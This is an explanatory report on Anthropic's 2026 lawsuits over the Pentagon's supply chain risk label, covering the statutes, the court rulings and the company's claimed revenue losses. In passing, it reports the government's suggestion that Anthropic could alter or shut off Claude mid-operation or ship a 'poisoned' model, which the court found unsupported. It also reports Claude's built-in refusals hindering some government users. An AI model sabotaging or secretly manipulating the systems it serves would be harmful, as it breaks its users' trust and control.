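# The financial harm Anthropic told the court it faced from the Pentagon blacklist

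## The dispute, the government's orders and the lawsuits

On March 9, 2026, the AI company Anthropic sued the US government in a federal court in San Francisco over the government's recent measures against it. Anthropic wrote in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that its contracts with private businesses were in doubt, which put hundreds of millions of dollars at risk in the near term. Krishna Rao, its chief financial officer, estimated in an accompanying statement that the measures could cut 2026 revenue across the whole business by several billion dollars.

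Several government measures together amounted to a blacklist of Anthropic. President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told companies that do business with the military to have no commercial dealings with Anthropic. The Department of Defense (the Pentagon, or in the court papers the Department of War) declared the company a "supply chain risk" under two statutes. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic sues the Pentagon after being labeled a threat to national security*, noted that the government had historically reserved that label for companies with ties to foreign adversaries.

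### What Anthropic sold, and to whom

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Its main product is Claude, a family of large language models that answer questions, write text and code and, with access to the right tools, carry out tasks for users. In March 2026 the company had more than 300,000 business customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), and its coding assistant, Claude Code, had made it a market leader in AI for programmers. Some customers use Claude directly, while others, including defense contractors, build it into products they sell.

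The government business was newer. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which ended the San Francisco case in August, describes its history. US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into the department's work. A month later Anthropic and the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, announced a deal to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

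The agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year. Losing all of it would explain only a small part of a loss in the billions, so most of the harm Anthropic claimed had to come from other customers.

### "All lawful uses" and the two limits

Anthropic attaches a usage policy to every model it supplies. The Pentagon's version was looser than the commercial one and allowed uses including the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It still barred the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human decision, or for the mass surveillance of Americans. These prohibitions were only contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the military used the model. The Pentagon worked under them for about two years, during which it gave the company a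 Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

The dispute began in fall 2025 during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause letting the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but refused to drop two of them. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include such a clause, which left his negotiators little room for an exception.

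Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. This matters for the disputed clause, because if the law has gaps, a promise to stay within the law does not close them. Hegseth replied that Anthropic's worries were "understandable", but that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised them and that would never hold a veto over it.

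Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the Washington case in April, Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own contractors and said it had never challenged this. According to the brief, Hegseth had already canceled the $200 million arrangement by then. Anthropic objected to being labeled a security threat and to the attempt to cut off its business with others as well, but it was not asking a court to make the Pentagon buy Claude.

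### From the ultimatum to the lawsuits

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic representatives. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon or any other agency. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, under which the government might declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since Hegseth would be calling the same company both a danger and indispensable. Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

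At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that already relied on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X, directing his department to make the designation and adding that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Anthropic would continue to serve the Pentagon for up to six months.

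The sentence about contractors was the greater threat to Anthropic's income, because on its face it covered purchases unrelated to defense, and many large companies sell something to the military. Anthropic also had a ready competitor in OpenAI, which, Nolan reported, struck its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the talks with Anthropic collapsed.

Hegseth's formal findings, dated March 3, came after the announcements, and Anthropic received notice of them on March 4. One letter, which Anthropic recorded as arriving at 8:48 p.m. Eastern, cited 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a law on sensitive military information systems. Another notice cited 41 U.S.C. § 4713, a separate procurement law. On the morning of March 4, Michael had emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and written, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and Anthropic sued on March 9. The White House defended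 the measures that day, saying the president would never let a "radical left, woke company" dictate how the military operates.

### Two statutes, two courts

Anthropic filed two cases on the same day because Sections 3252 and 4713 have different review processes, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explained. It could challenge the Section 3252 designation in an ordinary federal trial court, and it chose the one in San Francisco, where it is based. It also challenged the president's order and Hegseth's post there, naming more than a dozen agencies besides the Pentagon as defendants. Section 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Under that act, a company takes its challenge directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice, as Hickey (2026) described in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*.

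Anthropic claimed financial harm in both courts. On March 11 it asked the D.C. Circuit for an emergency stay, which would have suspended the Section 4713 exclusion during the case. It offered evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a running summary of the Washington case, records that the court refused the stay on April 8.

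Anthropic challenged the blacklist in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. She struck down the Section 3252 designation and blocked both the president's order and Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors. In Washington, a three-judge panel upheld the Section 4713 exclusion by two votes to one on September 25, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Neither case is over. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the Washington case. The government's appeal of an earlier ruling by Lin in the San Francisco case was still open in October, according to the Clearinghouse's page *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

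That earlier ruling, of March 26, was a preliminary injunction, a court order that blocks a measure while the case is decided. The August ruling was a summary judgment, a final decision without trial, which a judge can give when the parties do not dispute any fact that matters to the outcome. The type of ruling a company seeks affects what it must prove about its losses and when. To get a preliminary injunction, it must normally show irreparable harm, meaning injury that money awarded later could not repair. Lost sales alone fit that test poorly, because money can make up for them. So on the day it sued, Anthropic needed evidence of harm to its reputation and its customers' trust as well as its revenue.

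### The executives behind the figures

Anthropic submitted its evidence in declarations, which are written statements of fact made under penalty of perjury. They let a judge act within days, before any witness has appeared in person. Anthropic attached declarations from five of its own people to its first motion, and three of them contain the financial evidence. The company stood to gain from that evidence. The threat of perjury discourages an executive from inventing a canceled contract more than from overstating a forecast of losses for the rest of the year, because an inflated forecast is much harder to expose.

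The company-wide estimate comes from Krishna Rao, whose appointment as chief financial officer Anthropic (2024) announced in May 2024. He had held the same post at Fanatics Commerce. Neomi Rao, who shares his surname, is one of the three appeals judges in Washington. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) described her as questioning whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all.

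Paul Smith joined Anthropic in 2025 as its first chief commercial officer, according to Contrary Research, and his declaration covers the companies that buy Claude. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs the public sector business, addresses its federal business. Their evidence is more specific than Krishna Rao's because it concerns what particular customers did or said after February 27.

### Two ways of counting revenue

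The executives and the press describe Anthropic's business using two measures that are easy to confuse with money earned. Annual recurring revenue is the yearly value of the subscriptions and contracts in force on a given date. A customer who signs a two-year, $20 million contract immediately adds $10 million to it, and canceling removes the same amount. Run-rate revenue is the revenue from a recent month or quarter multiplied up to a full year. A company that took in $1 billion in February has a run rate of $12 billion, regardless of what it earned in earlier months.

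The gap between these measures and actual earnings is wide for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Krishna Rao said in his declaration that its revenue was more than $5 billion "to date". Reuters, in an article quoted by the forum user latinodev, compared this with the company's run-rate figures of $14 billion on February 12 and $19 billion at the end of that month. These figures can all be correct because they measure different things. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the $5 billion was revenue under standard accounting rules from 2023 through December 2025, whereas the $19 billion was an annual figure projected from a short and very good recent period.

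The claimed harm looks much larger beside the $5 billion figure than beside the $19 billion one. If the blacklist had cost Anthropic $3 billion, for example, that would be more than half of the first figure but less than a sixth of the second. Neither is quite the right comparison for Krishna Rao's estimate, which concerned the revenue Anthropic would actually earn during 2026. The $5 billion covers only revenue from before 2026, and the $19 billion assumes that sales would stay at their February level until the end of the year.

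## What each order barred, and what is still in force

The amount of Anthropic's 2026 revenue that the blacklist could affect depended on which customers each measure bound. The four measures overlap but differ greatly in scope. The Section 3252 designation concerns what goes into the military's most sensitive computer systems, while Hegseth's post covers all commerce between Anthropic and any company that does business with the military. A defense contractor that took the post literally had to stop using Claude, but one that followed only the two statutes could keep using it for most purposes.

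### The president's order

Trump's order applied only to federal agencies, not to private companies. It covered future contracts as well as current ones, because he wrote that the government would not do business with Anthropic again. It also covered all work, whether sensitive or trivial. Judge Lin's opinion supporting the March injunction, *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), gives the example of the National Endowment for the Arts, which could no longer have used Claude to design its website.

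Neither Trump nor Hegseth cited a law authorizing his order. Trump also did not say whether an agency's "use" of Claude includes a contractor's product that contains the model, or a contractor's own work with it. Some agencies assumed the widest meaning. Lin's August judgment quotes an internal State Department instruction to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor). The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause any work it funded "where Anthropic's AI model or AI capability is being used".

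### Hegseth's post

Hegseth, by contrast, gave an order to private companies, barring the military's contractors, suppliers and partners from commercial activity with Anthropic, effective immediately. Lin pointed out that, on those terms, a company using Claude to run its customer service chatbot could not be a defense contractor. Selling to Anthropic is also commercial activity, so a cloud provider with Pentagon contracts would have had to stop renting computers to Anthropic.

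At a hearing on March 24, Lin asked the government's lawyer what law permitted such a ban. The lawyer said he knew of none, and agreed that the sentence had "absolutely no legal effect at all". He also agreed that the Pentagon did not intend to drop contractors for dealings with Anthropic that were separate from their military work. He said any legal force the post had came through the Section 3252 designation. When Lin asked why Hegseth would publish a statement that had no legal effect and did not reflect his department's plans, the lawyer said he didn't know.

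The government refused to agree to an injunction against the ban. Its lawyer said the Pentagon was still assessing the situation and "will take action as needed". If the ban had no legal effect, the government would have lost nothing by agreeing, so its refusal gave contractors a reason to keep worrying. The Pentagon could also enforce the ban without a legal basis, because, as Lin noted in August, it has broad freedom to choose its contractors and could quietly decline to give new work to a company that ignored Hegseth. He had not withdrawn the post by then.

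The concession came 25 days after Hegseth's post, in answer to a judge's questions. The post ended with "This decision is final," and a contractor deciding in early March whether to keep Claude had only the post to go on.

### Section 3252 and sensitive military systems

Section 3252 began as part of the defense authorization act for 2011. Congress worried that the globalization of the technology industry had left military networks open to attack, so it let the defense secretary exclude suppliers that posed a supply chain risk. Congress defined that risk as the danger that an "adversary" might sabotage a national security system, plant harmful functions in it or otherwise "subvert" it, to spy on or disrupt it. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions mentioned foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements".

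The power is limited to what the law calls covered systems, which are information systems used for national security, such as those for intelligence work, for commanding military forces, or for equipment that is an integral part of a weapon. The Pentagon's payroll system would not normally qualify. The exclusion can also extend to a covered item of supply, which is information technology that is bought for inclusion in a covered system and could endanger that system if compromised.

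The Pentagon's procurement regulations also cover equipment that a contractor uses, if the contract requires it or requires its use to a significant extent in performing a service or supplying a product. They exclude equipment that a contractor acquires "incidental to a contract". Claude is covered if the Pentagon orders an intelligence system that contains it, but the exception probably applies to an ordinary subscription that a contractor's staff also happen to use on the project.

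Hegseth's letter to Anthropic kept to this wording. It applied to the use of Anthropic's products in covered systems, took effect immediately and had no end date, though the company had thirty days to appeal. At the March hearing, the government's lawyer said the designation barred Anthropic from acting as a prime contractor or subcontractor "in covered settings". He also agreed that a contractor could use Claude Code under a general license to write software for a national security system, which shows how little of Anthropic's commercial business the designation covered.

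Lin explained in both of her rulings that Section 3252 does not let the defense secretary keep a company out of other agencies or order every defense contractor to stop dealing with that company.

### Section 4713 and work for the Pentagon

Section 4713 applies to information technology that an agency buys and, unlike Section 3252, is not limited to national security systems. It also defines the risk more loosely. According to the D.C. Circuit's September opinion, the definition covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt or manipulate how it works. Unlike Section 3252's definition, it omits the word "adversary" and uses "manipulate" instead of "subvert". The outcome of the Washington case came to depend on those differences.

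An agency head who finds such a risk can authorize "covered procurement actions," which include refusing to contract with the supplier and barring subcontracts that use the supplier for agency work. The agency head must first find in writing that the action is necessary and that nothing less intrusive is reasonably available. The supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond beforehand, but the agency head can postpone both when an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. Hegseth postponed them. Anthropic could then ask the Pentagon to reconsider, and it told the court on June 4 that it had received the department's decision, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

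Hegseth's determination binds the Pentagon and does not stop the Treasury or NASA from buying Claude. When the D.C. Circuit refused a stay on April 8, it said that under the determination the Pentagon had canceled its contracts with Anthropic, begun removing Claude and prohibited its contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor on Pentagon work. The Pentagon had not stopped contractors from using Claude on work for anyone else, the court said. Amodei had similarly written to customers on March 5 that the designation applied only to Claude's use "as a direct part of" Pentagon contracts.

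The judges were not sure how much the Pentagon had formally done, so they ordered both sides to address whether it had taken any specific covered procurement actions. A determination under Section 4713 only authorizes an agency to act, so a contractor also needs to know what the agency has actually forbidden.

### The Pentagon's instructions on March 5

A memo that the Pentagon's chief information officer sent to its leadership on March 5 came closest to setting out what was barred in practice. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the appeals court dated the order March 6. The memo gave the department 180 days, or until the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products "from all DoW systems and networks". It also required the department to take them off the lists and marketplaces it uses to buy technology. The prohibition applied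 to all defense industry contracts, and officials were to write it into every current and future one.

"All systems" is much broader than the covered systems of Section 3252, so the memo fits Section 4713 better. The memo also changed the position of contractors. Hegseth had sent his letters to Anthropic, so a contractor could dispute whether they applied to it. Once the contractor's own contract contains a clause, it risks a breach if it misreads the clause.

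Several trade associations told Lin that their members did not know whether the Pentagon would reject a product already on the market because it contained code that Claude had written. The members also did not know whether they could keep hosting Claude, alongside dozens of other models, for commercial customers with no connection to defense.

### Four uses of Claude

The table applies each measure to four hypothetical uses of Claude to show how much the measures differ. A weapons maker builds Claude into a command system for the Pentagon. Its programmers use Claude Code, under a general license, to write other military software. Its personnel department uses Claude for payroll. A grocery chain uses Claude to forecast demand. The table treats each measure as Trump or Hegseth issued it, before any court intervened.

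| Use of Claude | President's order | Hegseth's post | Section 3252 designation | Section 4713 exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built into a military command system | Forbidden after the phase-out | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Claude Code for writing military software | Unclear | Forbidden | Allowed | Unclear |
| Payroll at the weapons maker | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
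| Grocery chain | Allowed | Forbidden only if the chain does business with the military | Allowed | Allowed |

The command system is the easy case because it is a covered system that contains Claude, and Anthropic is supplying part of the Pentagon's order. Only the timing is confusing. Hegseth told contractors to stop at once but told Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, and Claude often reached the Pentagon through contractors' platforms. The Clearinghouse records that Anthropic raised this contradiction with the appeals court in March.

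It is much harder to say whether programmers can keep using Claude Code on government work. The government's lawyer settled the question for Section 3252, but Lin had asked him only about the measures in the San Francisco case. Section 4713 forbids subcontracts that use Anthropic to perform work for the agency. A general software license does not look much like a subcontract, which suggests that programmers can keep using Claude Code. But when the D.C. Circuit said in April that contractors remained free to use Claude for work for other clients, it did not say the same about work for the Pentagon. The president's order is no clearer. A program written with Claude's help does not contain Claude, so an agency running it is arguably not using Anthropic's technology, but the National Nuclear Security Administration's instruction to pause work suggests otherwise.

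Only Hegseth's post bars a military contractor from using Claude for payroll. Neither statute applies, because payroll is unrelated to any covered system and isn't work for the Pentagon. Trump's order doesn't apply because no agency is using Claude. The statutes and Trump's order don't cover the grocery chain's use of Claude either. An ordinary chain can also ignore Hegseth's post, because it does no business with the military. But the post would cover a chain that sells food to military bases, because Hegseth set no minimum amount of business and didn't require any connection between the groceries and the AI.

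Most of Anthropic's 300,000 business customers presumably resemble the payroll department or the grocery chain more than the weapons maker. The only measure relevant to them was a ban that the government's lawyer called legally meaningless. They had no legal duty to leave, so any large loss among them had to come from fear, confusion or dislike of the controversy.

### Why Lin ruled for Anthropic

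Lin's injunction of March 26 blocked everything except the Section 4713 exclusion, which was not before her. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) barred the agencies that Anthropic had sued from carrying out the president's order. It also barred the Pentagon from enforcing Hegseth's post or the Section 3252 designation, and from sending contractors any guidance based on them. Lin delayed the injunction for seven days and required Anthropic to post a $100 bond. The government appealed on April 2, the day the delay ended, but did not ask for an emergency suspension.

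The judge specified that her order did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from moving to another supplier by any lawful route. The order returned all the parties to where they had stood on February 27, before the posts.

At that stage Lin had to decide only whether Anthropic was likely to win. By August she had the government's full record, which she called "slim". The entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, dated March 2, three days after Hegseth had announced the decision. Michael argued that Anthropic's restrictions amounted to an "operational veto" and therefore met the definition of a supply chain risk. Lin disagreed. In her view, Congress had aimed Section 3252 at covert sabotage, not at companies that openly insist on a contract term.

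The government had by then changed its account of the danger. In mid-March Michael had told the court that Anthropic might well alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. Anthropic replied that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. The government then argued that a future version might arrive already "poisoned". But Lin observed that many suppliers could hide something in an update, and the Pentagon tests each new Claude model before installing it. Anthropic differed from other suppliers only in having asked questions and argued with the Pentagon in public. If this were enough to make a supplier a potential adversary, she reasoned, the limits that Congress wrote into the law would mean nothing.

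She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. The Pentagon's regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. This one came from Michael while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Hegseth also had to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but he did not discuss any in his letters to the committees.

The government defended the contractor ban by arguing that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote, because he plainly lacked the authority to order it, and that there was therefore no official action for a court to review. Lin pointed out that this reasoning would let officials escape review of an unlawful order precisely because it was unlawful. She held that the ban was a final decision and struck it down because the government could name no law behind it.

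Anthropic's victory was less complete on the president's order. Lin rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, mainly because Anthropic had mentioned the relevant statutes only in passing. She still ruled against the agencies that carried out his order, because they had taken part in punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, which violates the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She ruled in favor of the agencies Anthropic had sued that had done nothing in response to the order. She refused to delay the permanent injunction for even a week, because the government had been under the earlier one for five months without showing that it did any harm.

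### Why the appeals court ruled for the Pentagon

On September 25 Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reached nearly the opposite result on Section 4713. The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and those restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. The majority wrote that the Pentagon was left uncertain whether Claude "would perform as needed and intended".

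CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains how the two judges in the majority read Section 4713. They took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" a product, and "deny" to mean to decline to grant or allow something. Neither verb requires a bad motive or secrecy. On this reading, a company that openly trains its model to refuse a task can be a supply chain risk, whatever its reasons, even though this would hardly be sabotage in the ordinary sense.

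Judge Karen Henderson dissented on this point. She read the same list of verbs together with the history of the act and concluded that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who commit subversive acts by deception. She objected that under the majority's definition, a contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction on its product becomes a risk as soon as the Pentagon considers the restriction unreasonable. Software licenses routinely restrict what buyers may do, so the definition could cover a great many suppliers.

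The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies and had joined a brief supporting Anthropic in the case, agrees with her. It argues that the ruling turns a defense against foreign espionage into a means of pressing suppliers over their contract terms. CCIA's description of the majority's definition fairly reflects contractors' concerns, since they now have to ask whether the Pentagon might object to their own license terms.

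The courts conflict partly because the two statutes are worded differently. Section 3252 uses "adversary" and "subvert", which suggest an enemy, while Section 4713 uses the broader terms "any person" and "manipulate". A judge could consistently hold that Anthropic meets the definition in Section 4713 but not the one in Section 3252.

The constitutional rulings are much harder to reconcile, because both courts were looking at the same events. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking out. The company's restrictions had been in place for two years, and no one at the Pentagon called them a security risk until the argument became public. The majority in Washington found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for the company's views on AI regulation. Lin also held that fair procedure required giving Anthropic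 a chance to respond before the designation, whereas the majority thought prompt notice and a chance to contest the exclusion afterwards were enough.

Lin's account of the two years before the dispute is the more detailed, and it fits poorly with a sudden discovery of danger. But her ruling does not fully answer the majority's valid point that Claude's refusals are real and that a military customer has reason to care about them, whatever Anthropic's motives. In the 2025 episode that Lin examined, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. This was weak evidence of sabotage but reasonable evidence that a supplier's built-in limits can hinder a government user.

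### What binds contractors now

In its October request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even where nobody has shown hostility or a bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). It also cited the ruling's conflict with Lin's decision. The court had not answered by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, but they show that the court is willing to step in.

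The Section 4713 exclusion has been in force since Hegseth put it into effect in March, and the appeals court refused to suspend it in April. A timely request for rehearing normally delays the court's mandate, which is what makes its judgment take effect, but that delay would not lift the exclusion. Even a decision to rehear the case would not lift it unless the court also granted a stay.

In San Francisco, the government's appeal of the March injunction was paused at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin's August judgment still governs the other three measures. Contractors therefore do not have to obey Hegseth's ban on commercial activity or the Section 3252 designation, and the agencies under Lin's injunction may not carry out the president's order. Those agencies can still decline to buy Claude for ordinary reasons of price or quality.

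The Section 4713 exclusion is therefore the only measure that binds defense contractors in December 2026. They may not use Anthropic as a subcontractor on Pentagon work or build Claude into what they deliver to the Pentagon, but they may use Claude for other customers and for their own internal business. It is still unsettled whether a programmer may write Pentagon software with Claude Code, and a contractor would have to check the wording of its contract or ask its contracting officer.

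The March 5 memo carried out Hegseth's decisions under both Section 3252 and Section 4713. Lin's rulings bar the Pentagon from enforcing it under Section 3252, but Section 4713 appears to support the same instructions on its own, so anti-Anthropic clauses in contractors' contracts may still be in force.

The September ruling could also affect other agencies. Their heads can use Section 4713 too, and the majority's definition does not require them to show that Anthropic intends harm. An agency that Lin has barred from following the president's order could try to get a similar result by making its own determination under Section 4713. It would have to justify that determination separately, and Anthropic could challenge it in the D.C. Circuit.

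## Business lost with federal agencies

Some federal agencies stopped using Claude within hours of the president's order. Thiyagu Ramasamy, the head of Anthropic's public sector business, forecast in his declaration how much government revenue the company would lose. His figures are large for a business less than two years old, but even the largest for 2026 is well below the billions Anthropic claimed across the whole company.

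### What Anthropic expected to earn

Anthropic began supplying defense and intelligence agencies in November 2024 through a partnership with Palantir, which makes data analysis software for the military. In a public statement on the dispute, Anthropic said it was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified government networks and in the national laboratories. It also said the Pentagon and other security agencies used Claude for work including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

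Claude's use elsewhere in the government is harder to measure. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at the end of February that at least five agencies, including the Pentagon, were deploying or testing Claude. Anthropic later gave the San Francisco court evidence about all 17 agencies it had sued. Each agency had a contract for Claude, used it through another company, had said it would stop using it, or helped other agencies get it.

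Before the start of 2026, Anthropic forecast "several hundred million dollars" in public sector annual recurring revenue for that year, according to the March opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A Reuters summary of the declarations in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* gives the expected figure as more than half a billion dollars. The higher number may be more exact, or Anthropic may have raised its forecast after a good January. Both accounts say this revenue quadrupled between December 2025 and the end of January 2026, and that Anthropic expected the business to reach billions of dollars within five years.

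Ramasamy expected Anthropic to immediately lose more than $150 million of annual recurring revenue from existing and expected Pentagon contracts. He said the whole public sector business could "shrink substantially or disappear altogether" if defense contractors also cut ties. Claude often reaches the government inside a contractor's product, so Anthropic could probably also count some of the half billion dollars as lost sales to contractors. Adding the two losses together would count that revenue twice.

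These figures are yearly rates, so they overstate what Anthropic would have earned during 2026. If its public sector annual recurring revenue had risen evenly from $100 million in January to $500 million in December, it would have earned about $300 million over the year. The $150 million also includes contracts Anthropic only expected to win. The $200 million agreement averaged at most $100 million a year, so at least a third of the $150 million had to come from other Pentagon work, signed or unsigned.

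The five-year forecast is weaker evidence. A business that quadruples in about a month is probably still small, and a few large contracts can produce the whole increase. Growth like that shows strong demand, but it is a poor guide to sales in 2030. Unnamed insiders went further in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), predicting that a lasting blacklist would cost Anthropic tens of billions of dollars in direct and indirect contracts in the coming years. Anthropic's forecast for the public sector was in the billions, so most of the insiders' figure would have to come from indirect business or a longer period.

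### How a federal agency buys Claude

Unlike a private company, a federal agency needs assurance that Claude is secure before it can sign up. For cloud services, this assurance usually comes through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). A supplier goes through one detailed security review, and each agency can use the results to decide whether to authorize the product for its own staff. In June 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA) and the Pentagon authorized Claude at the highest levels for unclassified work, including work with sensitive information. Classified projects also require a facility clearance, which Anthropic already had.

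The agency also needs a contract. It can negotiate one itself, but ordering through GSA is usually quicker. Agencies across the government can order from GSA's schedule, a set of long-term supplier contracts with terms and price ceilings that GSA has already negotiated. Under a newer program called OneGov, GSA bargains with technology companies for the whole government, as it did in its August 2025 agreement with Anthropic. GSA also runs USAi, a website where agencies can test and use AI models from several companies.

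Through these shared channels, Anthropic can reach many agencies without winning over each one separately, but GSA can also cut off many buyers with one decision. When GSA took Claude off USAi, agencies that had been trying it there lost access even if they had no complaint about it. An agency that still wanted Claude would have needed another way to buy it, and its officials would have had to explain why they were buying a product the president had just told them to stop using. The August 2025 agreement also covered Congress and the courts, which do not take orders from the president, so ending it would affect customers his order did not reach.

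An agency can also block a sale during security review. On February 28, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorize a Claude model and told the requester that its use was "strictly prohibited". Claude's FedRAMP authorization did not prevent the refusal, because each agency still decides for itself whether to authorize a product.

### What the agencies did

The August judgment of the US District Court for the Northern District of California describes how the agencies responded, based largely on their own emails and announcements. These records are better evidence than Anthropic's forecasts, since the agencies had no reason to exaggerate the company's losses. Judge Lin had to decide which agencies had made a final decision to stop using Claude and which had taken only interim steps. The table leaves out the Pentagon, whose decision she also treated as final, and three agencies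 that took no action: the National Endowment for the Arts, the Social Security Administration and the Federal Reserve Board.

| Agency | Action | Date in 2026 | Lin's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Services Administration | Took all Anthropic models off USAi | February 27 | Final |
| Office of Personnel Management | Blocked access to Claude | February 27 | Final |
| Federal Housing Finance Agency | Announced the end of all use | By March 2 | Final |
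| State Department | Told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic | By March 2 | Final |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Refused to authorize a Claude model | February 28 | Final |
| Treasury | Announced the end of all use | March 2 | Final |
| Energy Department | Issued stop-work orders to Anthropic | Early March | Final |
| Department of Homeland Security | Told staff to block Anthropic's tools | Early March | Final |
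| Department of Health and Human Services | Announced that it would disable Claude | By March 2 | Interim |
| NASA | Ended at least some access | Around February 28 | Interim |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Told staff to take Claude off a website | Early March | Interim |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | Suspended access until it received guidance | March 3 | Interim |
| Commerce Department | Removed Anthropic's products from several offices | Early March | Interim |

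The government argued that the agencies had done only "internal IT housekeeping" by choosing among optional AI models. Lin rejected this for the agencies in the final group because they had said they were carrying out the president's order. Their decisions also had immediate consequences, since Anthropic lost each agency as a client and could not seek new business there. She found too little evidence that the agencies in the interim group had reached final decisions. Health and Human Services, for example, was still asking staff on March 2 to look for alternatives to Claude.

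The distinction decided only Anthropic's claim that the agencies had imposed a penalty without legal authority. Anthropic won its free speech and due process claims against both groups.

Lin's categories are also an imperfect guide to lost income. GSA wrote that it would "suspend" Anthropic's models, yet she called its decision final. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency issued stop-work orders, which normally halt work under a contract without ending it. An agency that suspends Claude may stop paying for it, just as one that terminates it does, but it can come back more easily because it may still have a contract and an approved product.

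Most of these agencies moved much faster than they had to. The order gave civilian agencies six months to phase out Anthropic's technology, according to Nextgov's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026), but the Treasury removed Claude within a week. The most likely explanation is that civilian agencies did not yet depend on Claude much. If so, Anthropic lost many civilian customers at once but little current revenue, and the greater loss was the chance to sell them more. The Energy Department may be an exception because its laboratories had worked with Anthropic for longer. One of them, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, told the company it was shutting Claude down.

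### What the injunction restored

Lin's March injunction took effect on April 2, 34 days after the president's February 27 order. Even if Anthropic had been earning $500 million a year from the public sector and had lost all of it immediately, those 34 days would have cost it about $47 million. The actual loss was almost certainly smaller, because the Pentagon kept using Claude and the $500 million was a forecast. Agencies would have to stay away for much longer to cause a loss as large as Ramasamy feared.

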